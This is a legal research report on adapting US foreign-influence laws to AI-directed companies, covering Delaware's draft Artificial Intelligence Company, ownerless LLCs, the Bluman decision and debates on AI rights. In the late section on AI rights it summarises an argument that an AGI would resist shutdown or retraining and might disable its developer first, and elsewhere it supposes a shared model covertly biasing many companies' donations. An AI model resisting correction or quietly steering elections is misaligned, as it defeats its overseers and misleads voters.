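# Foreign-influence law as a template for restricting political activity by AI-directed entities

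## The laws on foreign influence and the entities they might be extended to

United States law restricts what foreigners may do in the country's politics and in a few parts of its economy. Foreigners may not pay for election campaigns, and people who do political work for a foreign government must register publicly. Foreign investors may own only a limited share of a radio station, and many states bar them from buying certain land. Congress and the state legislatures wrote these rules at different times and for different reasons, but each is hard to apply when foreigners act through American people or companies. For example, a foreign government can hire an American lobbyist, and a foreign billionaire can own a Delaware company.

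An *AI-directed entity* is a legal entity, such as a company, whose decisions an AI system makes in practice, whoever legally owns it. Such a company could donate to candidates, buy advertisements or hire lobbyists, and a legislature that wanted to prevent this could adapt the laws on foreign influence. It is unclear whether that would work. Where no named author has drawn the comparison, this report has to make it by replacing "foreign" with "AI-directed" in the statutes and working out how they would apply to particular companies.

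### The four regimes

The federal ban on foreign campaign money covers federal, state and local elections. It prohibits *foreign nationals* from donating to candidates or parties and from making *independent expenditures*, which is spending that urges the election or defeat of a candidate without coordination with any campaign. A foreign national is a foreign principal (a foreign government, political party, person or organisation) or anyone who is not a US citizen, US national or lawful permanent resident.

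The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, or FARA, works by disclosure. It covers *agents* of foreign principals: people and firms who act for them in the United States at their order or request, or under their direction or control. An agent may do political work for a foreign principal but has to register with the Department of Justice and disclose the work. ("Agent" here is the old legal word for someone who acts for another. Software that acts on its own is an "AI agent", and the shared word is a coincidence.)

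The Communications Act of 1934 caps the share that foreigners may hold in a company with a radio or television licence, or in that company's parent, and bars foreign governments from holding a licence.

States set most of the rules on foreign ownership of land, and these vary widely. Some states ban foreigners in general, or people and companies from listed countries, from buying farmland or land near military bases. Others cap the acreage they can own. The federal government requires foreign owners of farmland to report their holdings.

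### How an AI can come to direct a company

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, sign a contract in its own name or be sued. A company can do all of these things, so anyone who wants software to act with legal effect has a reason to have it act through a company.

An organization can make a binding decision that no human knows about, often without anyone intending this. In Cambridge Blog's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern, a law professor, described a colleague who did not know his own salary. The employer was about to raise it through a bulk computerised process, so possibly no human knew the new figure, but the raise was still binding. Software can now take over far more than payroll. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, described Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in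 April 2026 as an experiment, where an AI agent named Luna decides on inventory and prices and hires the employees.

Humans can also keep their positions but leave the decisions to software. Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person, but a director who signs whatever the software proposes meets this requirement. Such a director might be in breach of the duty of care, but that matters only if somebody finds out and sues. In *Algorithmic entities*, a short piece for a legal newspaper, LoPucki (2018) reported a consensus among legal scholars that anyone can put an algorithm in control of a corporation without violating any law.

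Bayern's own proposal removes the humans altogether. It relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, a form of business whose owners (its *members*) do not answer for its debts and whose internal rules come mostly from a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, started from money. Bitcoin had made it possible for a program to do business on its own account, without a bank and without a financial existence tied to any person. What the program lacked was legal standing, and an LLC could supply it. The route has four steps:

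1. A human founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder withdraws, and the company now has no members.
4. The company goes on existing, with the operating agreement still in force and the software's outputs still binding on it.

Step 2 relies on a common legal device. Contracts routinely attach legal effects to outside events, as when rent goes up because a price index has risen, and a program's output can serve as such an event. An operating agreement can provide that the company accepts an offer whenever the program returns "yes". The program supplies the content of the decisions without becoming a legal person or owning anything, and the company is the legal person that contracts and pays.

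Step 3 is the doubtful one. The uniform LLC act that many states have copied dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that this is only a default rule, which the founder can override in advance, because it is not on the act's list of provisions that an operating agreement may not change. That is a respectable reading of the text, but a judge might think that the 90 days exist so that a dead owner's heirs can find a successor, and that no legislature meant to allow ownerless companies by leaving an item off a list. To get around the problem, the founder could instead form two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and leave, so that each company has a member but no human is a member of either. No court seems to have ruled on either arrangement.

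Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has raised a different doubt. She told the state's AI commission that an AI agent could raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, as GovTech reported. This doubt does not apply to Bayern's route, in which a human founds the company. Patibanda-Sanchez has since co-written a piece that takes a more permissive view. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) says that several states have no clear legal bar to a company that an AI agent runs without any human in charge, restating the conclusion of a 2023 essay that John Nay co-wrote in *Science*.

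Lynn LoPucki reads the law much as Bayern does and finds it alarming. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law-review article behind the newspaper piece, is about legal entities that have no human controllers. LoPucki argues that they will prosper first in crime, terrorism and other anti-social activity, where they have the greatest advantage over human-run firms. A company's legal identity also lets an algorithm conceal what it is while it trades and accumulates wealth. In LoPucki's view, four features of company law make this hard to contain. Algorithms can lawfully control LLCs and many kinds of foreign entity. An entity can move from one state's or country's law to another's quickly and easily. Governments do not know who controls the entities they charter. Jurisdictions also compete for charters, so a strict one loses business to a lax one.

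Not knowing who controls an entity is the worst of these problems for a restriction on political activity, because a rule against AI-directed donors is hard to apply if the state that chartered the donor never learned who or what runs it.

"No human controllers" is a narrower idea than AI direction. Arbel (2026) proposes "A-corps", which humans own and AIs run. The human owner makes someone answerable for the AIs' actions. The company owns the computing power and other resources the AIs need, so they have something to lose and a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Arbel argues that, over time, this sorts a shifting population of programs into persistent entities with coherent aims, which respond to liability as a rational firm would. If so, these entities would also have a stake in tax law, energy prices and AI regulation, and therefore the usual business reasons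 for spending money on politics.

The definition of an AI-directed entity does not depend on ownership, so it covers both Bayern's ownerless LLC and Arbel's A-corp. It also covers an ordinary corporation whose board no longer exercises its own judgment. This breadth helps if the aim is to cover actual control, but it makes cases harder to prove. Whether an AI directs an entity "in fact" is a matter of evidence and degree, and most companies that use AI fall somewhere between full human control and full AI control.

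### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

If AI-run companies get their own legal form in the United States, Delaware is a likely place for it. Nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Quinn. After the state legislature passed a resolution on the subject, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) formed a subcommittee to draft a framework for testing AI agents in corporate governance. This led to a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). One chapter would set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its own rules for participants. Another would create a new type of entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

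An AIC has exactly one member. Its manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and pursues "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". If the company loses its AI agent, the member has 30 days to designate another and runs the business in the meantime. The certificate of formation, a public document, must state that an AI agent manages the company, and the company's name must include "AIC" or the words it stands for. Anyone who sees the name therefore knows what kind of company it is, which is not true of a shop like Andon Market or of a zero-member LLC.

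The member must contribute enough cash, at the start and later, to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The AIC must be able to continue as a going concern and pay its debts as they fall due, with sufficient capital for its line of business. Its cash and its surplus of assets over liabilities must also each reach a minimum that the Secretary of State will set, though the draft gives no figure. In exchange, the member is shielded from liability unless they used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that they knew or should have known fell outside its stated purpose.

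The manager has to document every action in a signed record, and the member may inspect any record the company keeps. An investigator could use these records to find out who chose a particular donation more easily than at most human-run companies. The public would see little of this documentation, because records that the state obtains in running the sandbox are exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, although officials may share them with federal agencies.

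The draft also presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that it intends its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. This could matter for political spending, because much of the law on campaign money and foreign agents depends on what someone knew or intended, which is otherwise hard to prove for software. A Delaware presumption would not settle a federal case, but Congress could copy it.

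How much the AI agent controls the AIC is debatable. The member can change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", can dissolve the company at will, and may decide to pay out profits. The software runs the company in the sense that it makes the daily decisions, but the member could also be said to run it, since the member configures the software and can switch it off. Any law that depends on who controls the company will have to define which kind of control counts.

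An AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking, whether or not it seeks a profit. The draft contains no limit on political activity. Its principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware in June 2026 that "anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company," and companies can spend money on politics. A few general provisions would still restrict an AIC's political activity. It has power to act only within its statement of purpose, so an AIC formed to run a bakery might risk dissolution if it began to fund Senate candidates, but a founder could include political advocacy in the statement from the start. During the trial, an AIC may test its product only with other entities, not individuals, and the official in charge may suspend a participant for conduct contrary to public policy. The waivers do not affect federal law, so federal campaign finance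 rules would apply to an AIC as they do to other companies.

The draft sets no nationality rule for individual members. It defines "individual" as "a living human being", which includes foreigners living abroad, and its tax provisions allow for a non-resident member. A member that is a company must be a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, but a foreigner can own any of these. The application form must cover items such as the criminal convictions and civil judgments of the applicant's key personnel. It does not have to cover the owners' citizenship, though the sandbox committee could add that.

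The company chapter allows an individual to be the member, but the sandbox chapter, which prevails, lets only a Delaware entity apply and requires the applicant to serve as the member. So during the trial, every AIC would have another company as its member, and a citizen who wanted an AIC would have to form an LLC first. Individuals could become members directly only if the legislature later took the company chapter out of the sandbox. Spotlight Delaware reported that Patibanda-Sanchez wants that to happen if the tests go well.

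Under the draft, an AIC that has no member dissolves, though it may keep trading for a reasonable time to get the best value for its assets. The operating agreement can't change this rule, which closes the gap that Bayern found in the uniform act. An AIC also can't be the member of another AIC, which rules out the simplest ownership circle. But the draft doesn't stop an AIC from owning an ordinary Delaware LLC, and such an LLC can be the member of an AIC. On the text alone, the LLC's owner could therefore transfer it to the AIC beneath it, leaving the two companies owning each other with no outside owner. The sandbox committee might well object if it learned of the transfer, but the draft only regulates transfers of the AIC, not of the company that owns it.

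### Where the proposal stands

According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly as of 19 November 2026. Spotlight Delaware expected its introduction in 2027. The bill would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax of $1,000 a year for each AIC. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could run for up to 24 months. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

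Its supporters assume that autonomous commerce will happen anyway. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal form gives injured parties an entity to sue for damages and makes the AI agent's conduct traceable, and that without one the activity will move offshore, onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Both have a stake in the matter. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership that is developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed to the formation fees. Company taxes and fees already bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, which illustrates LoPucki's worry about competition for charters. A more basic weakness in the argument for traceability is that AICs are optional, so an operator who prefers not to be traceable can keep using an ordinary LLC.

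The dispute over Delaware's plan has so far been about liability and secrecy, and has hardly touched on elections. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, announced an investigation into the plan's "potential for harm" and "lack of transparency", in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Comer asked Governor Matt Meyer for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Meyer's office was reviewing the letter in late October. Andrew Baker, a Berkeley law professor, objected more narrowly that the liability shield looked too generous for the justification offered.

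Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 enacted laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and inanimate objects. These laws do not stop an AI-directed company from donating or signing contracts, because the company is itself a legal person. North Dakota's definition of "person", for example, excludes AI but includes organisations, so an LLC directed by a program has the same standing there as any other LLC. An Ohio bill of 2025, House Bill 469, would also bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers, but it would not reach a human director who signs whatever the software proposes.

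### Six test cases

Whether a foreign-influence rule would cover an AI-directed entity depends on who owns it, who makes its decisions and how much it spends. The hypothetical cases below vary these facts a little at a time.

1. A company's staff use an AI system to draft political advertisements. A human manager reads each advertisement and approves each payment. Plenty of firms already work in roughly this way, so a rule that catches this one has probably gone too far.
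2. A corporation has a human board, which asks an AI system which candidates and causes to support. The directors vote on every recommendation. They have never rejected one.
3. An AIC has one member, a US citizen. Its AI agent chooses which campaigns get money, and the citizen takes no part in the choice. (In this direct form the case assumes that the company chapter has left the sandbox. During the trial, the citizen would own a Delaware LLC, and the LLC would be the member.)
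4. The AIC is the same and its AI agent behaves in the same way, but the member is a Delaware company whose owner is a foreign national. The certificate of formation shows only the Delaware company.
5. A company has no human member at all. Its founder has left, by Bayern's route or through a circle of companies that own one another, and software decides what it spends on politics. Nobody owns it, however far up the chain one looks.
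6. An AI agent spreads political messages on social media. Nobody instructed it to, no company stands behind it, and the whole effort costs a few dollars' worth of computing.

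## Why foreigners may be excluded from politics, and whether the reasons apply to AI

The First Amendment protects election spending as political speech and association, so a government needs a strong reason to forbid it to one class of people. Courts have accepted that there is such a reason for foreigners. Judges and scholars disagree about what that reason is, and some versions of it fit an AI-directed company much better than others.

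### The argument in *Bluman*

The usual starting point is *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission*, an opinion that Brett Kavanaugh (2011) wrote for a federal court in Washington seven years before joining the Supreme Court. The plaintiffs were two professionals working in New York on temporary visas. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer, wanted to give money to three candidates, print flyers for Barack Obama's re-election and hand them out in Central Park. Asenath Steiman, a medical resident with Canadian and Israeli citizenship, wanted to give to Senator Tom Coburn and to whoever became the Republican presidential candidate, as well as to the party's Senate campaign committee and the Club for Growth, an outside group. The federal ban prohibited all of this, including the flyers.

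The plaintiffs conceded that Congress could bar foreigners who live abroad, but argued that it could not bar people living lawfully in the country. Kavanaugh assumed that the ban had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, under which a law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. The argument for upholding the ban has four steps:

1. Foreign citizens in the United States have many of the same constitutional rights as Americans, but the government may exclude them from activities "intimately related to the process of democratic self-government".
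2. The government therefore has a compelling interest in limiting their part in self-government, and so in preventing foreign influence over American politics.
3. Giving money to candidates and paying for *express advocacy* (speech that openly calls for a candidate's election or defeat) are part of self-government.
4. The ban is narrowly tailored to that interest.

Step 1 rests on Supreme Court decisions known as the political-community cases. The Court let states bar foreign citizens from working as police officers (1978), public school teachers (1979, unless they intended to apply for citizenship) and probation officers (1982). It explained that a political community has to be able to define itself, and that "the right to govern is reserved to citizens". Kavanaugh drew on the same cases for step 3, reasoning that if supervising people on probation counts as self-government, financing an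 election campaign surely does too.

Step 4 was harder to defend, because many people and organisations that cannot vote may still spend money on elections, including minors, American corporations and citizens who live in another state. Kavanaugh answered that all of these are members of the American political community, and that the law's purpose was to limit participation by non-Americans, not by non-voters. This is the most important passage in the opinion for AI-directed entities, because an AIC or a Delaware LLC is an American company.

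The plaintiffs also pointed out that the ban exempts lawful permanent residents, who are foreign citizens too. Kavanaugh thought Congress could treat permanent residents differently because they live in the country indefinitely, may serve in its armed forces and have a long-term stake in its success. Temporary residents, he wrote, have "primary loyalty to other national political communities", some of which compete with the United States.

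Kavanaugh did not decide whether Congress could extend the ban to permanent residents, which he said would "raise substantial questions". His opinion does not support a ban on lobbying or on *issue advocacy*, meaning speech on public questions that stops short of express advocacy. Criminal penalties would require proof that the defendant knew the law. In a footnote, Kavanaugh added that the ban covers foreign corporations, but he did not explain when a corporation counts as foreign.

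The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 2012 without writing an opinion. Lower courts must follow the result, but the Court did not adopt the reasoning and could still uphold the ban on another ground.

### Two objections to the reasoning

Lori Ringhand, a law professor, offers another ground in *Contextualizing Corruption* (2023). Ringhand agrees with Kavanaugh's result in *Bluman* but not with his reasoning. Ringhand calls the political-community cases "remnants of an earlier, more xenophobic age". The Supreme Court has also become hostile to campaign finance rules that protect voters from persuasion, most famously in *Citizens United* (2010), which freed corporations to spend independently on elections. Ringhand argues that the *Bluman* opinion depends on an interest the Court no longer accepts, because it is about protecting voters from foreign persuasion.

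That reading is a little unfair to Kavanaugh, who described the harm as non-Americans taking part in self-government, whether or not they persuade anybody. But he also wrote of preventing foreign influence, and a flyer in Central Park can influence an election only by persuading a voter.

Ringhand would justify the ban as a way to prevent the corruption of officeholders. The Court generally treats independent spending as posing little risk of corruption, but it has never held that politicians feel no gratitude for it. It has even called responsiveness to donors a healthy part of democracy. Ringhand replies that no theory of democracy requires officials to be responsive to foreign financiers. Whether gratitude is corrupting depends on the relationship between the official and the spender, and the Court has recognised this in other contexts. It has upheld limits on the political activity of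 federal employees since 1882, and in 2009 it required a judge to step aside from a case involving someone who had spent heavily on the judge's election.

Foreign money is also unusually hard to police after the fact. Executive privilege protects a president's dealings with other countries, courts defer to the political branches on foreign affairs, and it is difficult to tell whether a foreign businessman is acting for a government. Ringhand argues that these obstacles justify banning the money outright instead of waiting to catch a corrupt bargain. Kavanaugh had expressly set the corruption argument aside and noted that the interest at stake was foreign influence.

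In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier are more worried about how far the reasoning could go. The holding is narrow, but they see nothing in the argument that would keep it narrow. Voters elect candidates to carry out policies, so if urging a vote for a candidate is part of self-government, urging a policy should be too. The same logic could justify restricting foreign funding of films and newspapers. They also object that Kavanaugh took the compelling interest from equal protection cases, which concern a different part of the Constitution, and passed over Supreme Court decisions on foreign propaganda that bear directly on speech.

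Kavanaugh did give some reason for the line, saying that the banned spending is "closely tied to the voting process". But Douek and Lakier identify a real problem with extending the opinion to AI. Most of what people fear from AI in politics is persuasion on a huge scale, and much of that would be issue advocacy or ordinary conversation, which *Bluman* does not allow a government to ban.

### Comparisons of AI to immigrants

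A few writers have compared AI directly to foreigners. The historian Yuval Noah Harari did so at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, in a talk transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said that every country would soon face an immigration crisis caused by "AI immigrants", millions of systems that travel at the speed of light and need no visas. People who worry about human immigrants say that they may take jobs, change the culture and be politically disloyal. Harari was not sure that these worries were justified for all human immigrants, but said that they definitely would be for AI.

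Harari predicted that the AI newcomers would have "some dubious political loyalties", probably to a corporation or government across the ocean, most likely in China or the United States. He then asked the leaders present whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons. A corporation such as Alphabet can already donate to a presidential campaign, but humans make its decisions. Harari said that AIs will soon be able to run a corporation without human executives, shareholders or trustees.

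Harari proposed no rule on campaign money in that talk. In a separate interview at Davos, he called for a worldwide ban on legal personhood for AI, according to Future of Citizenship's *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*. Like the state laws that already deny AI personhood, such a ban would not affect the first five test cases. Harari was also speaking to the world as a whole, and a French minister would see an AI system loyal to a Californian company as loyal to a foreign power, while a member of Congress would see it as loyal to a constituent.

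In *AI: Artificial Immigrants*, Katja Grace (2026), who writes about AI risk, describes advanced AI as immigration "as envisioned in the conservative nightmare". In this scenario, a mass of newcomers with different values work for very little, gain influence over the economy, politics and culture, and end up controlling everything, while half of the locals befriend them and try to hand it all over. Grace takes no position on whether this describes human immigration fairly, but thinks the AI version would be worse, because human immigrants presumably share a good deal with the locals simply by being human, while an AI's values might be radically alien.

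These predictions about what AI will do to a society do not show that the law's reasons for excluding foreigners also apply to AI, and neither Harari nor Grace goes through those reasons. The comparison below therefore uses the court opinions and Ringhand's article. It covers five possible grounds for exclusion: membership, loyalty, corruption, a stake in the outcome, and the voter's need to know who is speaking.

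### Putting "AI" in place of "foreigner"

Under current law, an AI system, like Bluman, is not a member of the American political community. It is not a citizen and cannot become one. If software could spend its own money, Kavanaugh's membership argument would apply to it with little change. But software owns nothing, so the spender will be a company, and Kavanaugh counted American corporations as members of that community.

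The opinion does not explain what makes a corporation a member of the community, though it once refers to entities "made up of" citizens. If that is the test, the AIC with a citizen owner (case 3) belongs. The AIC that a foreigner owns through a Delaware company (case 4) probably does not, and the ownerless company (case 5) cannot, because it is not made up of anyone. If a charter from an American state is enough, all three belong.

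A legislature might try to settle the matter by declaring AI-directed companies to be outsiders. The membership argument is compatible with this, because it mostly describes where a community has drawn its boundary, with little explanation of why. Bluman was excluded even though he lived under American law and felt its effects, which many democratic theorists would regard as a good claim to some say in it. But courts let Congress exclude foreigners from politics because Congress has long had exceptionally wide power over immigration and citizenship. Congress has no such tradition to rely on when it treats some companies registered in Delaware as outsiders and others as members.

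The loyalty argument applies less well to AI. Kavanaugh could say that temporary residents owe their primary loyalty elsewhere "by definition" because they are citizens of other countries, but an AI agent has no citizenship. It may well favour the interests of the company that trained it or of whoever wrote its instructions, and if they are in Beijing, the concern about a rival sovereign applies fully. But the problem then is foreign control, which a law on foreign influence could address without mentioning AI.

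Broadening the premise to cover loyalty to anything other than the American public would exclude far too many groups. An ordinary corporation puts its shareholders first, and a trade union its members, and both may legally spend money on elections. Grace's point about alien values better describes what people fear from AI, but it is a poor basis for a statute. A rule that silenced spenders because their values were wrong would discriminate by viewpoint, which the First Amendment almost always forbids.

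Ringhand's corruption argument depends less on who the spender is. A senator who wins with the help of $2 million in friendly advertising will be grateful for it, whether a person or a program chose to buy it. No familiar theory of democracy requires senators to be responsive to a program. In case 5 the senator could be responsive only to the program, so this part of the argument applies at least as strongly there as it does to a foreign businessman. In case 3 the senator could truthfully say that the money came from a citizen, even if that citizen has never heard of the senator.

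The argument about policing does not carry over to AI, because executive privilege and the delicacy of foreign relations have nothing to do with a bakery in Wilmington that an AI agent manages. If the bakery is an AIC, its signed records might make a corrupt bargain easier to prove than usual. If it is not, the obstacle to proof is the secrecy about control that worries LoPucki. Every anonymous LLC raises the same problem, which is a reason to find out who runs them.

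Congress also had evidence about foreign money when it first banned foreign contributions in 1966. A Senate inquiry had found that Philippine sugar magnates and other foreign interests were channelling money to congressional candidates. A court would probably want comparable evidence about AI-directed donors before it upheld a complete ban on their contributions.

The fourth ground is that foreigners do not have to live with the results. Kavanaugh quoted Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote that the framers of the Constitution feared foreigners because they had "no basic investment in the well-being of the country". This seems to describe software very well, since it won't be drafted, lose its health insurance or have children in the local schools. But a company that software runs can have a great deal invested, as Arbel's A-corps would. Such a company's stake is narrower than a person's,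 but an ordinary corporation's stake is narrow in the same way.

The law has never consistently excluded people from politics for their distance from the consequences. An American who moved to Portugal 30 years ago may donate to a Senate race, while Bluman, who worked in Manhattan, could not. Distance does explain the special treatment of permanent residents, whom Kavanaugh distinguished by their long-term stake. By that measure, an AI-directed company looks more like a visitor because, as LoPucki points out, it can move to another state or country with some paperwork.

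The last reason, that voters need to know who is speaking, is the one that applies best to AI. Congress, worried about Nazi propaganda, passed FARA in 1938 so that Americans could judge political statements knowing who was behind them. A voter today might reasonably want to know that no human chose the message in an advertisement, just as a voter in 1938 might have wanted to know that the German government had paid for a pamphlet. This reason applies whatever the AI's loyalties are and whoever owns the company.

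However, this argument supports disclosure, not exclusion. As Douek and Lakier note, the Supreme Court upheld FARA's labelling rules in *Meese v. Keene* because the rules did not censor anything. Disclosure also needs a sensible threshold. In case 1, a manager reads and approves every advertisement that the AI system drafts. If such advertisements required a label, most political advertising might soon carry one and voters would learn nothing from it. In case 6, the rule would bind nobody, since no person or company stands behind the messages.

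### When a citizen stands behind the company

A foreigner has a country and interests of their own, but an AI-directed entity may have no interests apart from those of its American owner. This is the main reason to doubt that the foreign-influence laws are a good model. Excluding the AIC in case 3 means stopping a citizen from spending their own money as they prefer, and nothing in *Bluman* supports that.

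The citizen in case 3 takes no part in choosing the campaigns, but citizens often delegate such choices. Someone who gives $100 to a political action committee, a fund that pools donations for campaigns, lets strangers decide which candidates will get it. If a citizen may leave the choice to a committee's staff, it is not obvious why a citizen who leaves it to software should lose a constitutional right. The argument for protection is stronger in case 2, because a human board votes on every recommendation, and the Constitution protects the directors' speech even if they put little effort into the decision.

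The first of two replies is that the humans behind a company matter because they make its decisions, and in an AI-directed company they do not. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that the analogy between corporations and AI fails for this reason. Corporations are groups of humans, and one can ultimately trace their decisions back to human agents and shareholders, whereas the actions of an AI system may be opaque even to its makers. Chesterman also fears that people would use AI persons as fronts to escape responsibility. Chesterman is arguing against legal personality for the AI itself, and accepts that corporate structures for AI systems could be created if necessary. The argument still bears on AI-directed companies, because humans own them, as they own ordinary corporations, but do not make their decisions.

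Federal election rules bar a foreign national from taking part in an American company's decisions about election spending, even if Americans own every share. The rule therefore depends on who makes the decision, not only on who owns the company. The reason is that a foreign decision-maker may be serving somebody other than the owners. Whether that reason applies to an AI agent depends on what the agent is actually pursuing. If it faithfully carries out its owner's political views, it is a tool and the spending is the citizen's own. If it has aims that the owner did not choose and would reject on learning of them, it is much closer to a foreign national taking part in the decision.

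The other reply is that many AICs may share the same model. Suppose 10,000 citizens each own an AIC that runs on one developer's model. Each citizen is formally a separate donor, but if the model is slightly biased toward one sort of candidate, the donations will lean the same way, and limits on individual donations will do little to contain the effect. This could happen without any of the owners wanting it or even noticing it. It resembles the foreign case more closely than anything about a single AIC does, because an outside party would be influencing an election through Americans who do not know that they are helping. Whether models behave this way when they choose donations is an empirical question. If they do, a rule aimed at the common source would fit the problem better than one that excluded each owner.

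The argument for exclusion depends heavily on who is behind the company. It is weak where a citizen owns the company and knows roughly what the software is doing, and stronger where the owner no longer knows. In case 4, the company can be excluded because its owner is foreign, which requires no new theory about AI. The argument for a ban is strongest in case 5, because it would not restrict any citizen's spending. Even then, *Bluman* might not be enough to support a ban if a court decided that a Delaware charter makes a company American.

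### Whether exclusion could wrong the AI

Bluman was excluded from American elections but, as a citizen of Canada, still had a political community of his own. An AI system excluded by American law would have no other political community. This does not matter if the system has no interests, but if some future system does, permanent exclusion begins to look unjust.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad 2025) develops this worry through an imaginary case. Emma is a whole-brain emulation, a computer system that copies the structure of human brains closely enough to have a mind like ours. Her makers test her, deceive her, alter her values and rent out the labour of her copies. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this plausibly wrongs her, and the tenth is disenfranchisement. Emma lives under legal, political and economic rules but has no vote, property or power to make contracts.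 Her makers also stop her from forming political opinions, because they want a product that offends nobody. Bradley and Saad argue that a rational agent with capacities like hers has a significant interest in having a say in the arrangements that affect her.

The argument is persuasive for Emma because she is, by stipulation, very probably conscious and thinks much as an adult human does. We can't assume the same of the software that runs a shop in San Francisco. Bradley and Saad extend their concern to the near-term successors of today's language models, and they hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests. But their complaint is that Emma has no say, and letting companies like hers donate to candidates would be an odd way to give her one. Since Emma controls no money, she would gain no influence from a rule that gave AI systems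 influence in proportion to the money they controlled.

Giving AI systems political rights also carries a risk, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes in *Debatable AI Persons*. He imagines systems that are 15% likely to be conscious persons and 85% likely to be ordinary artifacts. Treating them as full equals would require giving them a path to citizenship and the vote. If there were many of them, their political influence "could be enormous and unpredictable", and it would most likely belong to things with no interests to represent.

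One option is to give AI systems some rights and withhold others. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, as a way to keep humans safe. Its game-theoretic argument concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as humans and able to pursue long-term plans. Under present law, such a system is its developer's property. If its goals only partly match the developer's, the developer will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system will have reason to resist. The two are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by disabling the other first, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

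Enforceable contracts change the payoffs because they let both sides gain from trade. An AI might, for example, exchange a medical discovery for computing power. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and the prospect of many more makes peace worth more than a successful attack. Property rights are necessary because a contract is worthless to a party that cannot keep what it earns. Salib and Goldstein argue that a bare right not to be switched off would work less well, because humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it.

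Salib and Goldstein then ask whether AIs should also have political rights, such as the right to make campaign contributions. If politics is mostly a contest over how to divide public money, political rights are zero-sum and do nothing for peace. If politics also sets the rules of property and contract, AIs without political rights might find their other rights insecure, since a hostile government could tax away everything they earned. As evidence against this worry, they cite foreign corporations and non-citizen immigrants. These groups lack some or all political rights, yet American courts enforce their contracts, and governments rarely impose ruinous taxes on them, because such taxes would destroy the gains from dealing with them. They conclude that their framework "makes no strong prediction" about political rights.

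That comparison offers some support for using foreign-influence law as a model, because it suggests that a class of agents can take a full part in the economy for a long time while staying out of elections. But AIs would have less protection than foreigners do. Immigrants can often naturalise, and foreign companies have governments that will complain on their behalf and American subsidiaries that can lobby. Only their usefulness would protect AI systems that had property but no political standing.

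The proposal to grant AIs private rights also makes the question of political money more pressing for humans. An AI that can own property has something to donate, so a legislature that granted these rights without addressing campaign spending would in practice grant a political right as well. If the legislature chose to keep AI money out of elections, it could require itself to reconsider the ban after a fixed number of years. Foreigners can end their exclusion by becoming permanent residents or citizens, but a rule that applied simply to "AI" would offer no similar way out.

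## The ban on foreign campaign money

A legislature that wanted to keep AI-directed companies out of elections could borrow much of its wording from the ban on foreign campaign money, which restricts who may decide on political spending as well as whose money may pay for it. The ban is a short statute, 52 U.S.C. § 30121, *Contributions and donations by foreign nationals*. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), a six-member agency that enforces campaign finance law through civil penalties, has added a longer regulation and decades of advisory opinions.

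### What the statute and the regulation prohibit

The statute bans foreign nationals from making donations or independent expenditures "directly or indirectly". The ban also covers promises of money, gifts of anything else of value, and *electioneering communications*, which are broadcast advertisements that name a federal candidate shortly before an election. The statute also prohibits anyone from soliciting, accepting or receiving a foreign national's contribution.

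A company is a foreign national if it is chartered abroad or has its principal place of business there. Ownership is irrelevant, so a Delaware company with its head office in Ohio is not a foreign national even if one Canadian owns every share. An AI agent is neither an individual nor an organisation, so the definition does not cover it, wherever its developer is based.

The FEC's regulation is 11 CFR 110.20. It appears in the government's online edition of federal rules, the eCFR, as *Prohibition on contributions, donations, expenditures, independent expenditures, and disbursements by foreign nationals*, and has ten paragraphs:

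- Paragraph (a) defines the terms. People act "knowingly" if they know that the money is foreign, if they are aware of facts that make this substantially probable, or if they are aware of facts that would lead a reasonable person to ask and they fail to ask. Such facts include a foreign passport, a foreign address, a cheque from a foreign bank and residence abroad.
- Paragraphs (b) to (f) repeat the statute's bans on giving and spending, and apply them to gifts for party office buildings.
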